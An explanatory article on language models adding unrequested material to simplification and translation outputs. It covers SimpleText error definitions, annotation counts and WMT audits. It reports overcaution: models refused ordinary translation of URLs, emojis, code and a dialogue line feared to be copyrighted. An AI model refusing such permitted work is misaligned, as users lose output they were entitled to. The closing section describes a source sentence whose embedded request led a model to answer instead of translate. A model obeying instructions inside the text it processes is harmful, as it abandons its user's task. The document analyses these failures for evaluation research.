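# Out-of-scope generation by language models: unrequested comments, continuations, questions and translations in task outputs

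## What counts as out-of-scope generation

Out-of-scope generation is material in a language model's output that nobody asked for and the task did not need. For example, a model asked to rewrite a paragraph in simpler words sometimes does so and then adds an opinion or question about the paragraph, an invented next sentence, or a translation. An addition can be out of scope even if it is true.

Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2*. The source, or text to be transformed, is the abstract of a computer science paper on enlarging digital images. Enlargement exaggerates jagged edges, and the paper proposes a neural network that chooses better values for the pixels in between. A simplification system broke the abstract into shorter sentences and inserted several of its own. According to one, the method combines high-speed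 imaging with high-resolution video. According to another, the results were compared with other studies and "found to be inconclusive", but the abstract mentions only that the paper shows and evaluates them. The output ends with the claim that the methods are "designed to help people with mental health problems", although nothing in the abstract concerns medicine. A lay reader might well notice that this last claim is out of place, but the one about inconclusive results is just as baseless and much harder to spot.

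The system was an entry in SimpleText, a yearly competition on making scientific text readable for the general public. The competition runs at CLEF, a European forum for evaluating search and language software. It is a shared task, meaning that the organisers publish texts, teams submit their systems' outputs, and the organisers score them. Much of the vocabulary for unrequested additions comes from SimpleText. The organisers' motto for it, which Ermakova, Azarbonyad and colleagues repeat in *SimpleText CLEF 2026*, is "Simplify Scientific Text (and Nothing More)".

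### How a model writes, and how it stops

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick a less probable token. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, had a model simplify each passage five times, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and kept the version with the best score for suitable length, simple vocabulary and words retained from the source. Because the choice of tokens can vary, the same request to the same model can give different texts, and an addition that appears in one run may be missing from the next.

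The output ends when the model produces a stop token, which marks the end of a response, or when the software reaches a length limit. No step in this loop checks whether the task is complete. The stop token has a probability at each step, like any other token. After the last word of a finished simplification, tokens that would plausibly continue the text also have some probability, and if the model selects one of them, the text continues.

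A chatbot user sees separate messages, but the model receives one continuous string. A chat template is the fixed layout that combines the messages into that string, using special markers to show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the reply should begin. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) prints the layout of its prompts for Llama 2, a model from Meta. One pair of markers encloses the whole request, and a second pair inside it encloses a standing instruction: "You are a text generator. Reply with only one turn." The second sentence of that instruction makes sense only because a model can also write the user's next message and then answer it.

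Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a vast body of ordinary text, so it continues whatever it receives. Given one sentence from an abstract, it may well produce the next sentence. In instruction tuning, developers then train the model on examples of requests with good responses, usually laid out in the chat template and closed with a stop token, so that the model learns what an answer looks like and where one ends. In preference training, people or other models compare several responses to the same request, and developers adjust the model towards the responses that these raters prefer. Neither stage needs to include an explicit rule about scope, so what the model learns about it depends on where the example responses stopped and whether the raters rewarded or penalised extras.

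### The definition and its place among other errors

Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, made out-of-scope generation one of 14 error types in a scheme for judging simplified texts, and SimpleText adopted the scheme. Their annotation guidelines define it as "information that is unrelated to the task of simplification". The material may have something to do with the source, they add, so long as it is not a simplification of it. They list four forms:

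- an opinion about the source
- a completion of the source, that is, more information
- questions about the source
- a translation of the source

The other 13 types cover everything from stray punctuation to false claims.

| Group | What the annotator asks | Error types |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Would a fluent speaker write this? | Random generation; syntax error; contradiction; punctuation or grammar error; redundancy |
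| Alignment | Is the format correct? | Format misalignment; prompt misalignment |
| Information | Is the content accurate and relevant to the source? | Factuality hallucination; faithfulness hallucination; topic shift |
| Simplification | Does the response focus on simplifying? | Overgeneralization; overspecification; loss of informative content; out-of-scope generation |

Within the last group, Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor pair out-of-scope generation, which adds material the reader does not need, with loss of informative content, which omits something the reader needs, under the heading of content relevance. An output can carry several labels, and annotators applied the out-of-scope label to about one in six of the outputs they judged.

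The guidelines illustrate the label with a sentence about research on autonomous vehicles. The model simplifies it correctly, then starts describing a television show with David Hasselhoff in which the car drives itself, and breaks off in the middle of a remark about an episode. (The output gives the show's title as KITT, which was the name of the car; the show was *Knight Rider*.) The same example appears word for word as Example 1 and Example 2. The guidelines therefore illustrate completion but not opinions, questions or translations. This gap is unfortunate because the formal version of the definition handles those three forms worst.

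### Source facts, generated facts, important facts

The formal version treats a text as a set of facts. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (researchers, study, autonomous vehicles). Let S be the facts in the source, G the facts in the generated text, and I the facts that are important for the purpose of the simplification. I can include facts that the source lacks, such as the definition of a technical term. Writing A ∖ B for whatever is in A but not in B, Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor distinguish five sets:

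- Out-of-scope generation: G ∖ I
- Loss of informative content: (S ∩ I) ∖ G
- Summarization, the removal of unimportant source facts: (S ∖ I) ∖ G
- Clarification, the addition of important new facts: (G ∩ I) ∖ S
- Potential clarification, important facts that neither text contains: (I ∖ S) ∖ G

Only out-of-scope generation and loss of informative content are errors. Summarization and clarification are what a competent simplifier does on purpose.

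The autonomous-vehicle sentence, with a definition added, is a small test case. Suppose the source contains facts a and b (S = {a, b}), a lay reader needs a and c (I = {a, c}), and the model writes a, b, c and d (G = {a, b, c, d}).

| Fact | In the source? | Important? | Under the printed formula | Under the prose definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: researchers study autonomous vehicles | yes | yes | correct | correct |
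| b: this is an era of automation and robotics | yes | no | out of scope | no error |
| c: an autonomous vehicle drives itself | no | yes | clarification | clarification |
| d: a car in a television show drove itself | no | no | out of scope | out of scope |

The last two columns differ because the paper gives two definitions. The prose defines out-of-scope facts as "new and not important", but the formula printed beneath it omits "new". As printed, G ∖ I yields {b, d}, which counts b as an error even though b was in the source. By this formula, a word-for-word copy of any source that contains an unimportant fact would also have an out-of-scope error. Such a copy fails to simplify, but it adds nothing. The four forms in the guidelines are all additions, so the prose must be the intended definition. The formula that matches it is G ∖ (S ∪ I), which yields only {d}.

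### What the formula misses

The corrected formula still misses questions and translations, which are half of the forms it should cover. Suppose the model simplifies the sentence and then adds the question, "Why are companies so interested in these vehicles?" The question states no fact, and the fact it presupposes is already in the source, so G does not change and the formula registers no error. Now suppose the model instead appends a French version of its simplification. The French sentence states the same facts as the English one, and a set holds each member only once, so G again does not change, even though a user who wanted one plain English sentence would immediately notice either addition.

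Only completions fit the framework well. An opinion such as "This is a fascinating study" can be written as the triple (study, is, fascinating), but the framework sorts facts into true and false, and it is unclear which this one would be.

A definition based on stretches of text would work better than one based on facts. It would count a stretch as out of scope if it doesn't help carry out the request. Questions, translations and opinions would then be out of scope for the same reason as invented continuations. The guidelines already support this approach by referring to material unrelated to the task. This definition is less precise, because whether a stretch helps is a matter of judgement, whereas whether a fact belongs to a set is not supposed to be.

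The formula is also too broad. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor assume that every important fact is true and on topic, so a false or off-topic fact can never be important. They also assume that the source is entirely truthful, so a false fact in the output must be new. Every hallucination and every topic shift would then count as out-of-scope generation, and the three Information errors in the table would be subtypes of it. Annotators used the label more narrowly. They found at least one Information error in 508 outputs but out-of-scope generation in only 418, so at least 90 outputs lacked a label that the formula requires. The definition they used in practice is the one in prose. The set notation does show clearly that clarifications and out-of-scope facts are both new and differ only in whether they belong to I.

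### The boundary with helpful explanation

Nobody has specified what I contains, as Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor acknowledge. They note that technical details in a scientific text may be dispensable if the aim is to help language learners, but may be crucial if the aim is to help a non-expert understand the content. They leave a proper definition until someone has defined the needs of each audience. In the test case, fact c explains what an autonomous vehicle is. A robotics student doesn't need that explanation, so for that reader I shrinks to {a}, and c counts as an error instead of a clarification even though the output is the same.

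Instructions can also change what counts as out of scope. Condrey's entry worked on sentences from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence along with plain-language summaries. The prompt told the model to replace jargon with common words, remove statistical details in parentheses but keep the numbers of studies and participants, and keep each sentence to roughly its original length. It also said "Do NOT add explanations or new information" and "Output ONLY the simplified sentence". Under such a prompt, anything from outside the source is out of scope, including a definition that a patient might welcome.

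Researchers who judge outputs also draw the line in different places. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), a study of simplification between English and French, has an error category for "information addition" that covers unsupported clarifications, parenthetical examples and expanded abbreviations. Its example concerns a heart-monitoring test on women admitted to give birth. The reference, the text against which researchers compare an output, uses the abbreviations CTG and FCF. The language model wrote out CTG as cardiotocography, replaced FCF (a French abbreviation) with "fetal heart rate", described the procedure as a screening test, and added a sentence saying that it takes place when the mother arrives in the delivery room. The study counts all of this as added information because the reference has none of it. That seems too strict for FCF, which most English readers won't recognize,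 so spelling it out is a useful clarification. "Screening test" is a new medical claim and should count as added information. The delivery-room sentence is in between, since the reference already places the test "on admission" and only the room is new.

Whether content counts as added depends on the size of the source as much as on the reader. *DETECT* (2025), a paper on scoring German simplifications, gives examples that it rejected as training data. One simplification replaces "specimens" with "tigers" in a sentence reporting that India had only some 1,400 left about 15 years earlier. *DETECT* rejected it because a reader cannot infer tigers from the sentence. But the addition is very probably true, as India's official estimate in the mid-2000s was about 1,400 tigers, and the sentence is barely intelligible without it. The rest of the article presumably names the animal, which would make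 the change a sensible repair if the whole article were the source. SimpleText sets tasks on both single sentences and whole abstracts, so the same words can be an addition in one task and a faithful rendering in the other.

### Neighbouring terms

Unwanted content in a model's output is most often called hallucination, but that word usually means false or unsupported content, which is a separate matter from scope. In the scheme of Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, a faithfulness hallucination contradicts the source, as in the claim that researchers are "not at all" interested in autonomous vehicles. A factuality hallucination contradicts general knowledge, as in the claim that autonomous vehicles are vehicles that can fly. Both errors are part of the text that the user requested. The first is a failed simplification and the second a failed clarification. The television car, by contrast,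 is an addition that would be out of scope even if every detail were correct.

The sentence about mental health in the image-enlargement output is out of scope and, in everyday usage, also a hallucination. Under the formal scheme, however, any off-topic fact counts as a topic shift, whether true or false, and the hallucination labels apply only to on-topic facts. The sentence is the most glaring invention in the output, but the scheme classifies it as a topic shift rather than a hallucination.

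The same paper defines topic shift in two ways. Its formula covers any off-topic fact the model generates, while its guidelines cover only content that relates to the task or the prompt but not to the source. In one of the guidelines' examples, the model writes a definition of simplification instead of the simplified sentence. In the other, the prompt includes a worked example about drones, and the model simplifies that text again instead of the sentence about vehicles. The mental-health claim fits the formula but not the guidelines, because it doesn't relate to the task or, as far as anyone can tell, to the prompt.

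A model's remarks about its own work don't fit neatly under any of these labels. The data that Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues describe include outputs that open with "Here's the simplified sentence", and one that reads "I explained the complex terms directly within the simplified sentence". These remarks concern the output, while all four listed forms of out-of-scope generation concern the source. The guidelines for topic shift are a closer match, since they mention text about simplification. The remarks are clearly out of scope in the broad sense of material that does not belong to the task, because someone who pastes the result into a leaflet has to delete them.

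Prompt misalignment means that the model finishes the simplification and then starts a new exercise, adding prompt tags, another question, another source text or another answer. In the guidelines' example, the model completes its sentence, writes a query tag and then writes a new instruction to simplify something. This category overlaps with out-of-scope generation, because the guidelines list "another question" under prompt misalignment and "questions about the source document" under out-of-scope generation. A workable distinction is to treat a question as out of scope if it is about the document, and as prompt misalignment if it begins another round of the prompt's layout.

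"Overgeneration" has the least stable meaning of these terms. It ordinarily means producing more text than the task calls for, including both out-of-scope material and simple repetition. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues use it almost interchangeably with "hallucination" and "spurious" content, and their overview gives "spurious" two technical meanings. For a task on detecting bad sentences, they labelled a sentence spurious if more than 10% of its tokens could not be aligned with the source, so a thorough paraphrase can be labelled spurious without adding any facts. For an analysis of complete outputs, they counted the sentences left over after the procedure had matched the whole source to some part of the output. These leftover sentences are much closer to out-of-scope generation.

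The 2026 edition of SimpleText sorts errors into five types, which Condrey lists without defining: leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. Judging by the term "grounded overgeneration", the organisers now seem to count excess text as an error even when the source supports it.

In the Mu-SHROOM shared task, whose full title ends in "Hallucinations and Related Observable Overgeneration Mistakes", overgeneration has almost nothing to do with quantity. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers wrote factual questions from Wikipedia pages, collected answers from 38 language models in 14 languages, and had annotators highlight every span that contained "an overgeneration or hallucination". The working definition was content with facts that the reference page does not support, and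 annotators were to mark the fewest characters that would need changing to make the answer correct. A wrong year in a one-line answer therefore counts as an error, while three unrequested sentences that the page supports do not. *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) applies the same pairing of hallucination and over-generation to questions about scientific publications. Overgeneration rates from these tasks and from SimpleText therefore measure different things, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

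## Human annotation of simplified scientific texts

The best available estimate of how often simplification systems add unrequested material comes from Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, whose annotators marked out-of-scope generation in 418 of 2,659 judgements (15.7%). SimpleText's organisers had been counting such additions since 2022. Their earlier counts help in interpreting the 15.7% figure because they show how much systems differed and how easily a count can go wrong.

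### First sightings in 2022 and 2023

In 2022, five teams submitted 14 runs (each one system's complete set of outputs) to the simplification task. Ermakova, Ovchinnikov and colleagues had professional linguists judge 2,276 pairs of source and simplified sentences (*Overview of the CLEF 2022 SimpleText Task 3*, 2022). The linguists looked for 11 kinds of distortion, each with a fixed severity from 1 to 7.

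Some additions were bizarre. One source sentence says that access to information can be crucial when clinicians make decisions. The system repeated this, added that such information is often hard to find, and gave the phone number of the Samaritans, a British charity with a helpline for people in distress. Another output, about business news, ended by referring the reader to CNN's website. Both lines look like the standard ending of a news article. A third output credited a method for locating text to the University of California, San Diego, which the source sentence does not mention.

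The linguists classed the helpline number as an unnecessary detail (severity 1), the CNN line as redundancy (2) and the university as unsupported information (3). They gave nonsense a 7. They reasoned that an irrelevant insertion makes a text harder to read but removes nothing from it. That is fair for the helpline number, which no reader would mistake for part of the research, but seems too lenient for the invented university.

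In 2022, two runs by a single team, HULAT-UC3M, accounted for 110 of the 122 unnecessary details listed in the results. Their outputs were on average about two and a half times as long as the sources. The team's runs also explained difficult terms, which the organisers found very interesting, so some of the "unnecessary" details may have been attempts at clarification.

*Overview of the CLEF 2023 SimpleText Task 3* (Ermakova, Bertin and colleagues, 2023) covers 32 runs, most of them from language models. A master's student and a university translator annotated 425 pairs of source and simplified sentences by hand. They found false or unsupported insertions in 25 pairs (5.9%) and unnecessary details in 7 (1.6%). These percentages are rough because the pairs came from only 22 source sentences.

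The organisers also used software to count additions for the first time. The software aligned each output with its source and flagged any sentence that shared no tokens with the input. Most runs had such sentences for 0–1% of inputs, but four exceeded 20%, and one of those reached 55%. The rule can't be literal, because the sentence about mental health in the image-enlargement example shares "methods" and "with" with its source, yet the organisers display it as a whole-sentence insertion. Presumably a source word no longer counts once the software has matched it to another part of the output.

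The standard scores barely reflected the problem. SARI, the main one, compares the words a system kept, added and deleted with the choices people made in reference simplifications. An extra sentence lowers SARI only slightly, and a short one can even improve a readability score. One system replaced a description of what a wildfire app does with the statement that the app is available on the Google Play store. The annotator gave this invented statement the best possible marks for simplicity of syntax and vocabulary.

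### The 2024 count

In 2024, 15 teams submitted 52 sentence-level runs and 31 runs on whole abstracts. Ermakova, Laimé and colleagues (2024) repeated the software count in *Overview of the CLEF 2024 SimpleText Task 3*. Of 36 sentence-level submissions, 17 had spurious whole sentences for at least 10% of inputs, 14 for at least 20%, and 7 for at least 50%. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues cite these figures when they introduce the 2025 task on identifying and avoiding such content.

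The published results have 38 rows, not 36. Two pairs of rows have identical counts and scores, apparently because the same outputs appear under two names. Counting each pair once gives corrected totals of 15, 13 and 7 out of 36.

What the software flagged is a more serious problem. The table below lists six of the seven submissions above 50%, with a low-scoring one for comparison. Length, sentence counts and SARI come from the 578 test sentences, but the share flagged comes from a larger set of about 4,800 to 5,600 inputs.

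| Submission | Inputs flagged | Output length (source = 1) | Output sentences per source sentence | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arampatzis, DistilBERT | 100% | 1.03 | 3.00 | 19.0 |
| UZHPandas, 5Y_target_cot | 71% | 4.73 | 6.25 | 38.0 |
| UZHPandas, selection_sle_cot | 70% | 4.76 | 6.26 | 38.4 |
| UZHPandas, selection_lens_cot | 68% | 4.54 | 5.88 | 38.2 |
| UZHPandas, simple_cot | 61% | 3.44 | 2.67 | 39.6 |
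| UZHPandas, 5Y_target | 54% | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34.9 |
| Elsevier, run 1 | 1% | 0.87 | 1.06 | 43.6 |

The DistilBERT outputs were about as long as their sources and 95% similar to them, so they could have contained almost no invented sentences. The 100% figure was probably caused by unusual formatting, which the organisers warn can systematically disrupt the alignment.

The 5Y_target outputs averaged one sentence and were a third shorter than the source, so this system usually can't have added a sentence after its simplification. It wrote one sentence in words that the source did not contain, perhaps because it was writing for a five-year-old, as the run's name suggests. Some of those sentences may be invented, and others may be good simplifications. The 55% run from 2023 has the same profile.

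Of the seven submissions above 50%, only the four "cot" runs, all from one team, clearly added sentences. The abbreviation usually stands for chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so the extra sentences may include steps that nobody removed. The same team's "simple" run had spurious sentences for only 3% of inputs, against 61% for "simple_cot". The seventh submission, from an older type of neural network, has no published length figures.

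The software also could not flag an addition inside an otherwise faithful sentence, and it can miss an invented sentence that reuses the source's words. Translation professionals who read a small sample in 2024 found such a sentence at the end of a simplified abstract about digital tools for people with Parkinson's disease. The sentence was off-topic and described advice on managing "consultant work", a phrase that the source had used in a different context.

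For whole abstracts, the organisers checked only for spurious text at the end, and found it in 0–15% of abstracts, depending on the run. They also note that some additions may be helpful background. The count is therefore weak evidence for any particular rate, but good evidence that systems differed widely. Elsevier's eight runs with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, all had rates of about 1%, while three runs with the small model Llama 3 8B ranged from 3% to 10%.

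### The 2025 test collection

Human readers can recognise a good paraphrase and spot invented content that reuses the source's vocabulary. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor gathered sentence simplifications that teams had submitted in 2024, with sources from fields including medicine, telecoms and artificial intelligence. Ten annotators, including master's students in translation and technical writing at the University of Brest, answered yes or no to each of 14 error types for every output. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues describe the resulting dataset as 2,659 sentence pairs, the same as the number of annotations, which implies one judgement per output.

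The annotators found no error in 820 outputs (30.8%). The most frequent error was loss of informative content, with 520 cases (19.6%). Out-of-scope generation came second with 418 cases, ahead of faithfulness hallucination with 360 (13.5%). The annotators marked topic shift in 152 outputs (5.7%), prompt misalignment in 96 (3.6%) and factuality hallucination in 23 (0.9%).

These shares can't be added together, because one output can have several labels. The annotators gave 2,767 error labels to 1,839 faulty outputs, about 1.5 each. Between 418 (15.7%) and 666 (25.0%) of all outputs had at least one of out-of-scope generation, prompt misalignment and topic shift. The lower figure assumes that the two rarer labels occurred only alongside out-of-scope generation, and the higher one that no output had more than one of the three. The published counts don't narrow this range.

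They also don't separate the four forms of out-of-scope generation. The 418 cases could be almost entirely completions, with hardly any opinions, questions or translations. Nearly all the additions that the organisers chose to print over the years are invented statements, which suggests this is the case. The collection therefore can't show how often models append a question, for instance.

The 15.7% is also an average over very different systems. If additions were spread as unevenly across these systems as in the 2024 software count, most systems had a much lower rate and a few a much higher one. The average would then depend heavily on how many of the annotated outputs came from those few systems.

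All of these were research entries from 2024. Many teams used small or old models such as T5, GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, sometimes with little cleaning of the output, so the rate shouldn't be applied to the assistants people use at the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the rate has since risen or fallen. Better models probably continue into invented sentences less often, but Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues observed in 2025 that outputs increasingly contained model commentary alongside the simplification. They did not count this commentary separately.

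### How far the annotators agreed

With one judgement per output, the counts are only as good as the individual annotators. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor tested this on a separate set of 104 items that five annotators all marked. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which annotators agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if they assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa measures it within a group.

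| Category | Share of main collection | Fleiss' kappa | Cohen's kappa, lowest to highest pair | All five agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 22.0% | 0.38 | 0.19–0.75 | 67.3% |
| Alignment (includes prompt misalignment) | 5.2% | 0.45 | 0.25–1.00 | 76.8% |
| Information (includes topic shift) | 19.1% | 0.02 | 0.04–0.40 | 47.3% |
| Simplification (includes out-of-scope generation) | 43.9% | 0.26 | 0.12–0.49 | 25.2% |
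| No error | 30.8% | 0.34 | 0.16–0.73 | 38.9% |

No category's kappa exceeds 0.60, the paper's threshold for substantial agreement. If two annotators each found a simplification error in 44% of outputs, the rate in the main collection, they would agree on 51% of outputs by chance (0.44² + 0.56²). A kappa of 0.26 would correspond to agreement on about 64%. The real figures for the 104 items may differ because the researchers chose those items to represent every error type.

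Agreement on information errors was close to chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.02), so the topic-shift count deserves little confidence. Every pair of annotators had a higher Cohen's kappa than this. That can happen when some annotators use a label much more often than others, because Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's rates and is lower when those rates differ. If that happened here, the annotators had different thresholds for calling something an information error.

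The researchers also hid eight duplicates in the set to check whether annotators repeated their own judgements. Two of the five annotators were perfectly consistent, two scored 0.78 and one scored 0.56. With so few duplicates, one changed answer moves the score by more than 0.1. The researchers kept the least consistent annotator's work to make the dataset larger, but users can remove it.

They did not publish a kappa for out-of-scope generation alone. The 0.26 also covers lost content, overgeneralization and overspecification, so agreement on out-of-scope generation could be higher or lower. It is probably high when a simplification starts discussing a television show, and low when it adds a definition, because annotators must then decide what an unspecified reader needs. Most outputs do not have the problem, so if annotators wrongly applied the label to just 5% of clean outputs, those errors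 would account for more than 100 of the 418 cases.

### The 2026 edition

SimpleText met in Jena in September 2026 and again included a task on unwanted content, this time with medical texts from Cochrane and a label for each output sentence. Condrey trained a detector on 350,000 labelled pairs of source and output sentences, probably far too many for people to have labelled by hand. Most sentences in the data are correct, and leaked instructions and generation failures are rare, but Condrey gives no percentages to update the 2025 figures.

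Condrey reports that the errors tend to cluster towards the end of a document, and that once one sentence departs from the source, the next ones often do too. The evidence is indirect, since it is that a sentence's position and the amount of new vocabulary around it were among the most useful features for one of Condrey's classifiers. If the pattern holds, a single output can contribute many bad sentences, so a per-sentence rate from the 2026 data would not be comparable with the 15.7%, which counts each output once.

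## Audits of machine translation output

Scope is easier to judge in translation than in simplification because a translator only has to put the same content into another language, while a simplifier has to decide what a lay reader needs. A comment or a second version in a translation is therefore plainly an addition. Auditors also have a large public record to examine, since WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, publishes the outputs of systems in its shared task on general translation.

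Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, audited the 2024 outputs of eight general-purpose language models in eight language pairs. Three were proprietary (OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro), and the other five were Llama 3 70B, Aya 23, Command R+, Mistral Large and Phi-3 Medium. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the rates of verbose output are mainly of historical interest, but a translation that comes with a comment is still difficult to score.

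WMT's organisers had given each model three examples, each a source text followed only by its translation, and then asked it to translate a short text into a named language. The prompt did not forbid comments, but the examples made the expected format clear.

Briakou and colleagues labeled the outputs using Gemini 1.5 Pro with three separate prompts, which covered refusals to translate, multiple translations, and added commentary. They checked the flagged outputs by hand and found that about 90% of the labels were correct. They do not report what share of cases the prompts missed.

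### What the models added

Refusals were the most common deviation. Some models declined to translate text that looked harmful or copyrighted, and others declined web addresses, emojis and code. Claude 3.5 refused to translate a line of dialogue about alarms because it might be a copyrighted quotation or song lyric, and offered a summary instead. Social media posts accounted for 68% of refusals and news for 3%. Refusals differ from out-of-scope generation because the model fails to do the task, although the explanation that comes with a refusal is usually unrequested too.

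Short source texts without context triggered most of the commentary, and 83% of the outputs with commentary offered several translations. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced most of these. Given only the words "more miniature stuff", it wrote two German versions and explained that one was more colloquial. Even a human translator might want to know what that phrase referred to.

The remaining comments were each notes on a single translation. In one German output, Claude 3.5 replaced the dollar sign in a price of $699 with a euro sign, explained the change and offered a version with the dollar sign. This was a mistake because 699 dollars and 699 euros are different amounts, but a reader who can't see the source would learn of it only from the unrequested note. In a Chinese translation of a science fiction story, Command R+ inserted a translator's note in the middle of a sentence to explain that Cerberus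 is the dog that guards the underworld in Greek myth. Some readers would need that explanation, so it could count as a clarification.

GPT-4 and Aya 23 added almost no commentary to their translations. The labelling prompts flagged a few of their outputs, but Briakou and colleagues attribute these flags to labelling error. Aya 23 sometimes returned an empty output, so an output without commentary doesn't always contain a translation.

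The three worked examples probably kept these rates down. *Yes-MT's Submission to the Low-Resource Indic Language Translation Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry to another WMT 2024 task. Without examples, 66% of the outputs had extra text around the translation, such as an introductory phrase or an explanation. With ten examples, the share fell to 0.18%. The models and languages differed from those in the audit, but such a large drop suggests that a rate of commentary is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

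### The effect on rankings

WMT ranks systems partly by human judgement. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and give it a category and a severity. A text's score is the sum of the penalties for its errors, so lower scores are better. MQM has no category for a helpful alternative. In outputs that refused or commented, annotators most often marked additions, omissions and "non-translation", with penalties from 5 to 25 points. The penalty for the same kind of comment could therefore vary widely with the category an annotator chose.

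Briakou and colleagues recalculated the scores after removing every source text for which any of the eight models had refused or commented. This removed between 5% of the texts (for German) and 13% (for Czech). The table below gives the human scores for German. The last column is a rough estimate of each model's average score on the removed texts, assuming they made up 5% of the texts the annotators scored.

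| Model | MQM, all texts | MQM, after removal | Implied MQM on removed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.20 | 1.36 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.28 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.62 | 3.53 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 1.93 | 1.82 | 4 |
| Aya 23 | 3.09 | 3.10 | 3 |
| Command R+ | 2.01 | 2.02 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1 |

Gemini's score went from clearly worse than GPT-4's to better. Briakou and colleagues found a similar effect with MetricX-23, software that predicts human error scores. When they grouped models by whether the differences between them were statistically significant, Gemini was in the top group for two of the eight languages before the removal and six after it. They conclude that current evaluation penalises verbose models unfairly.

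Gemini and Claude lost points on the removed texts because of how they responded. If those texts were harder than the rest, the shift in scores after their removal would have little to do with comments. But harder texts should have lowered every model's score, and the scores of GPT-4 and Aya 23 barely moved when the texts were removed. The texts were apparently no harder than the rest for a model that just translated them.

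The recalculated scores don't establish that the penalties were unfair, because the removed outputs include refusals, which leave the reader without a translation and deserve a severe penalty. Most of Claude's deviations were refusals, so most of its improvement probably doesn't come from removing unfair penalties for comments. Gemini produced both refusals and comments, and the published scores don't separate the two. The filter also favours models that refuse or comment, because it discards many of their worst results but keeps other models' ordinary mistranslations. Gemini's recalculated scores therefore measure how well it translates when it outputs only a translation, and can't be used to determine where it should have ranked.

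The groups are less informative than the scores. In the German human evaluation, Command R+ moved from the second group to the first even though its score got slightly worse.

Using Gemini to label the outputs is a further problem, because Gemini was one of the systems under audit and all four researchers worked at Google, its developer. Gemini labelled its own outputs as the most verbose, so there is no obvious sign of bias in its own favour. But it may have detected its own style of comment more easily than other models' styles. Any of their comments that it missed would have stayed in the filtered set and counted against them.

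A more direct test would keep all the texts, delete the comments and all but the first translation of each text, and score the outputs again. Refusals would still count as failures, and any remaining improvement would be due to removing the comments alone.

### Making models conform or crediting alternatives

Briakou and colleagues discuss two possible responses. One is to make the models conform, either by instructing them to output only the translation or by using a structured format that puts comments and alternatives in separate fields. The other is to adapt the evaluation to consider context and allow it to reward useful alternatives. They point out that the first approach would make comparisons fairer but would leave helpful additions without credit, and that it might not stop refusals.

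Whether a system should return only a translation or add alternatives and notes depends on who receives the output. Software that inserts a translation into a web page needs exactly one version, while a person who asks a chatbot for the German for "more miniature stuff" may be better off with two versions and a note. Putting the translation and any additions in separate fields would suit both, because the software could ignore the additions. Evaluators could also score the two fields independently.

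WMT's next edition largely removed the conditions that had triggered comments. The organisers gave models whole documents, divided into segments of about 100 words, with an instruction but no worked examples (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Some models had trouble with the length. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the documents in one piece with the paragraph breaks intact, but Llama 3.1 8B managed only 27%, and the organisers fed it the rest paragraph by paragraph. The paper's error analysis covers copied source text and output in the wrong language but not comments, so it neither confirms nor overturns the 2024 audit.

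In 2026 the WMT organisers moved towards conformity by attaching instructions to each text, on matters such as formality, glossaries and valid JSON or HTML (WMT, 2026). Kocmi (2026) told participants in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that systems could disregard these instructions, but that failure to follow them would count as a translation error. A comment that broke a requested JSON structure would therefore be an error, even if it was useful. The organisers also planned a contrastive human evaluation, but announced no credit for alternatives.

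Less conspicuous additions were still common in some 2026 systems. Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, examined 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model, Hy-MT2, and found omissions or additions in 21.2% of them. The new model reduced that share by 74%, to about 5.5%. These figures combine omissions and additions, and an addition can be a single unsupported word, so the rate of comments may be far lower. Other language models did the labelling. When choosing between pairs of translations from a separate set, they agreed with experts in 60% of cases and the average human annotator did in 55%, neither much better than chance.

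### Source text mistaken for an instruction

A translation system can also go out of scope by answering a question or obeying a request in the source text, because the instruction and the source reach the model in the same string. In the simplest template used in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024), the source text follows an instruction that names the two languages and ends in a colon. Quotation marks or other delimiters can show where the source starts and ends, but the model still has to infer from context which words are instructions, and nothing forces it to treat the delimited text only as material to translate.

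One sentence in the study contains a request not to translate it, followed by a question about why veins appear blue. Instead of translating the sentence, an early OpenAI model replied in German that the blood in veins is rich in oxygen. The reply was also wrong, since most veins carry blood that is low in oxygen. Two later models translated the whole sentence, including the request.

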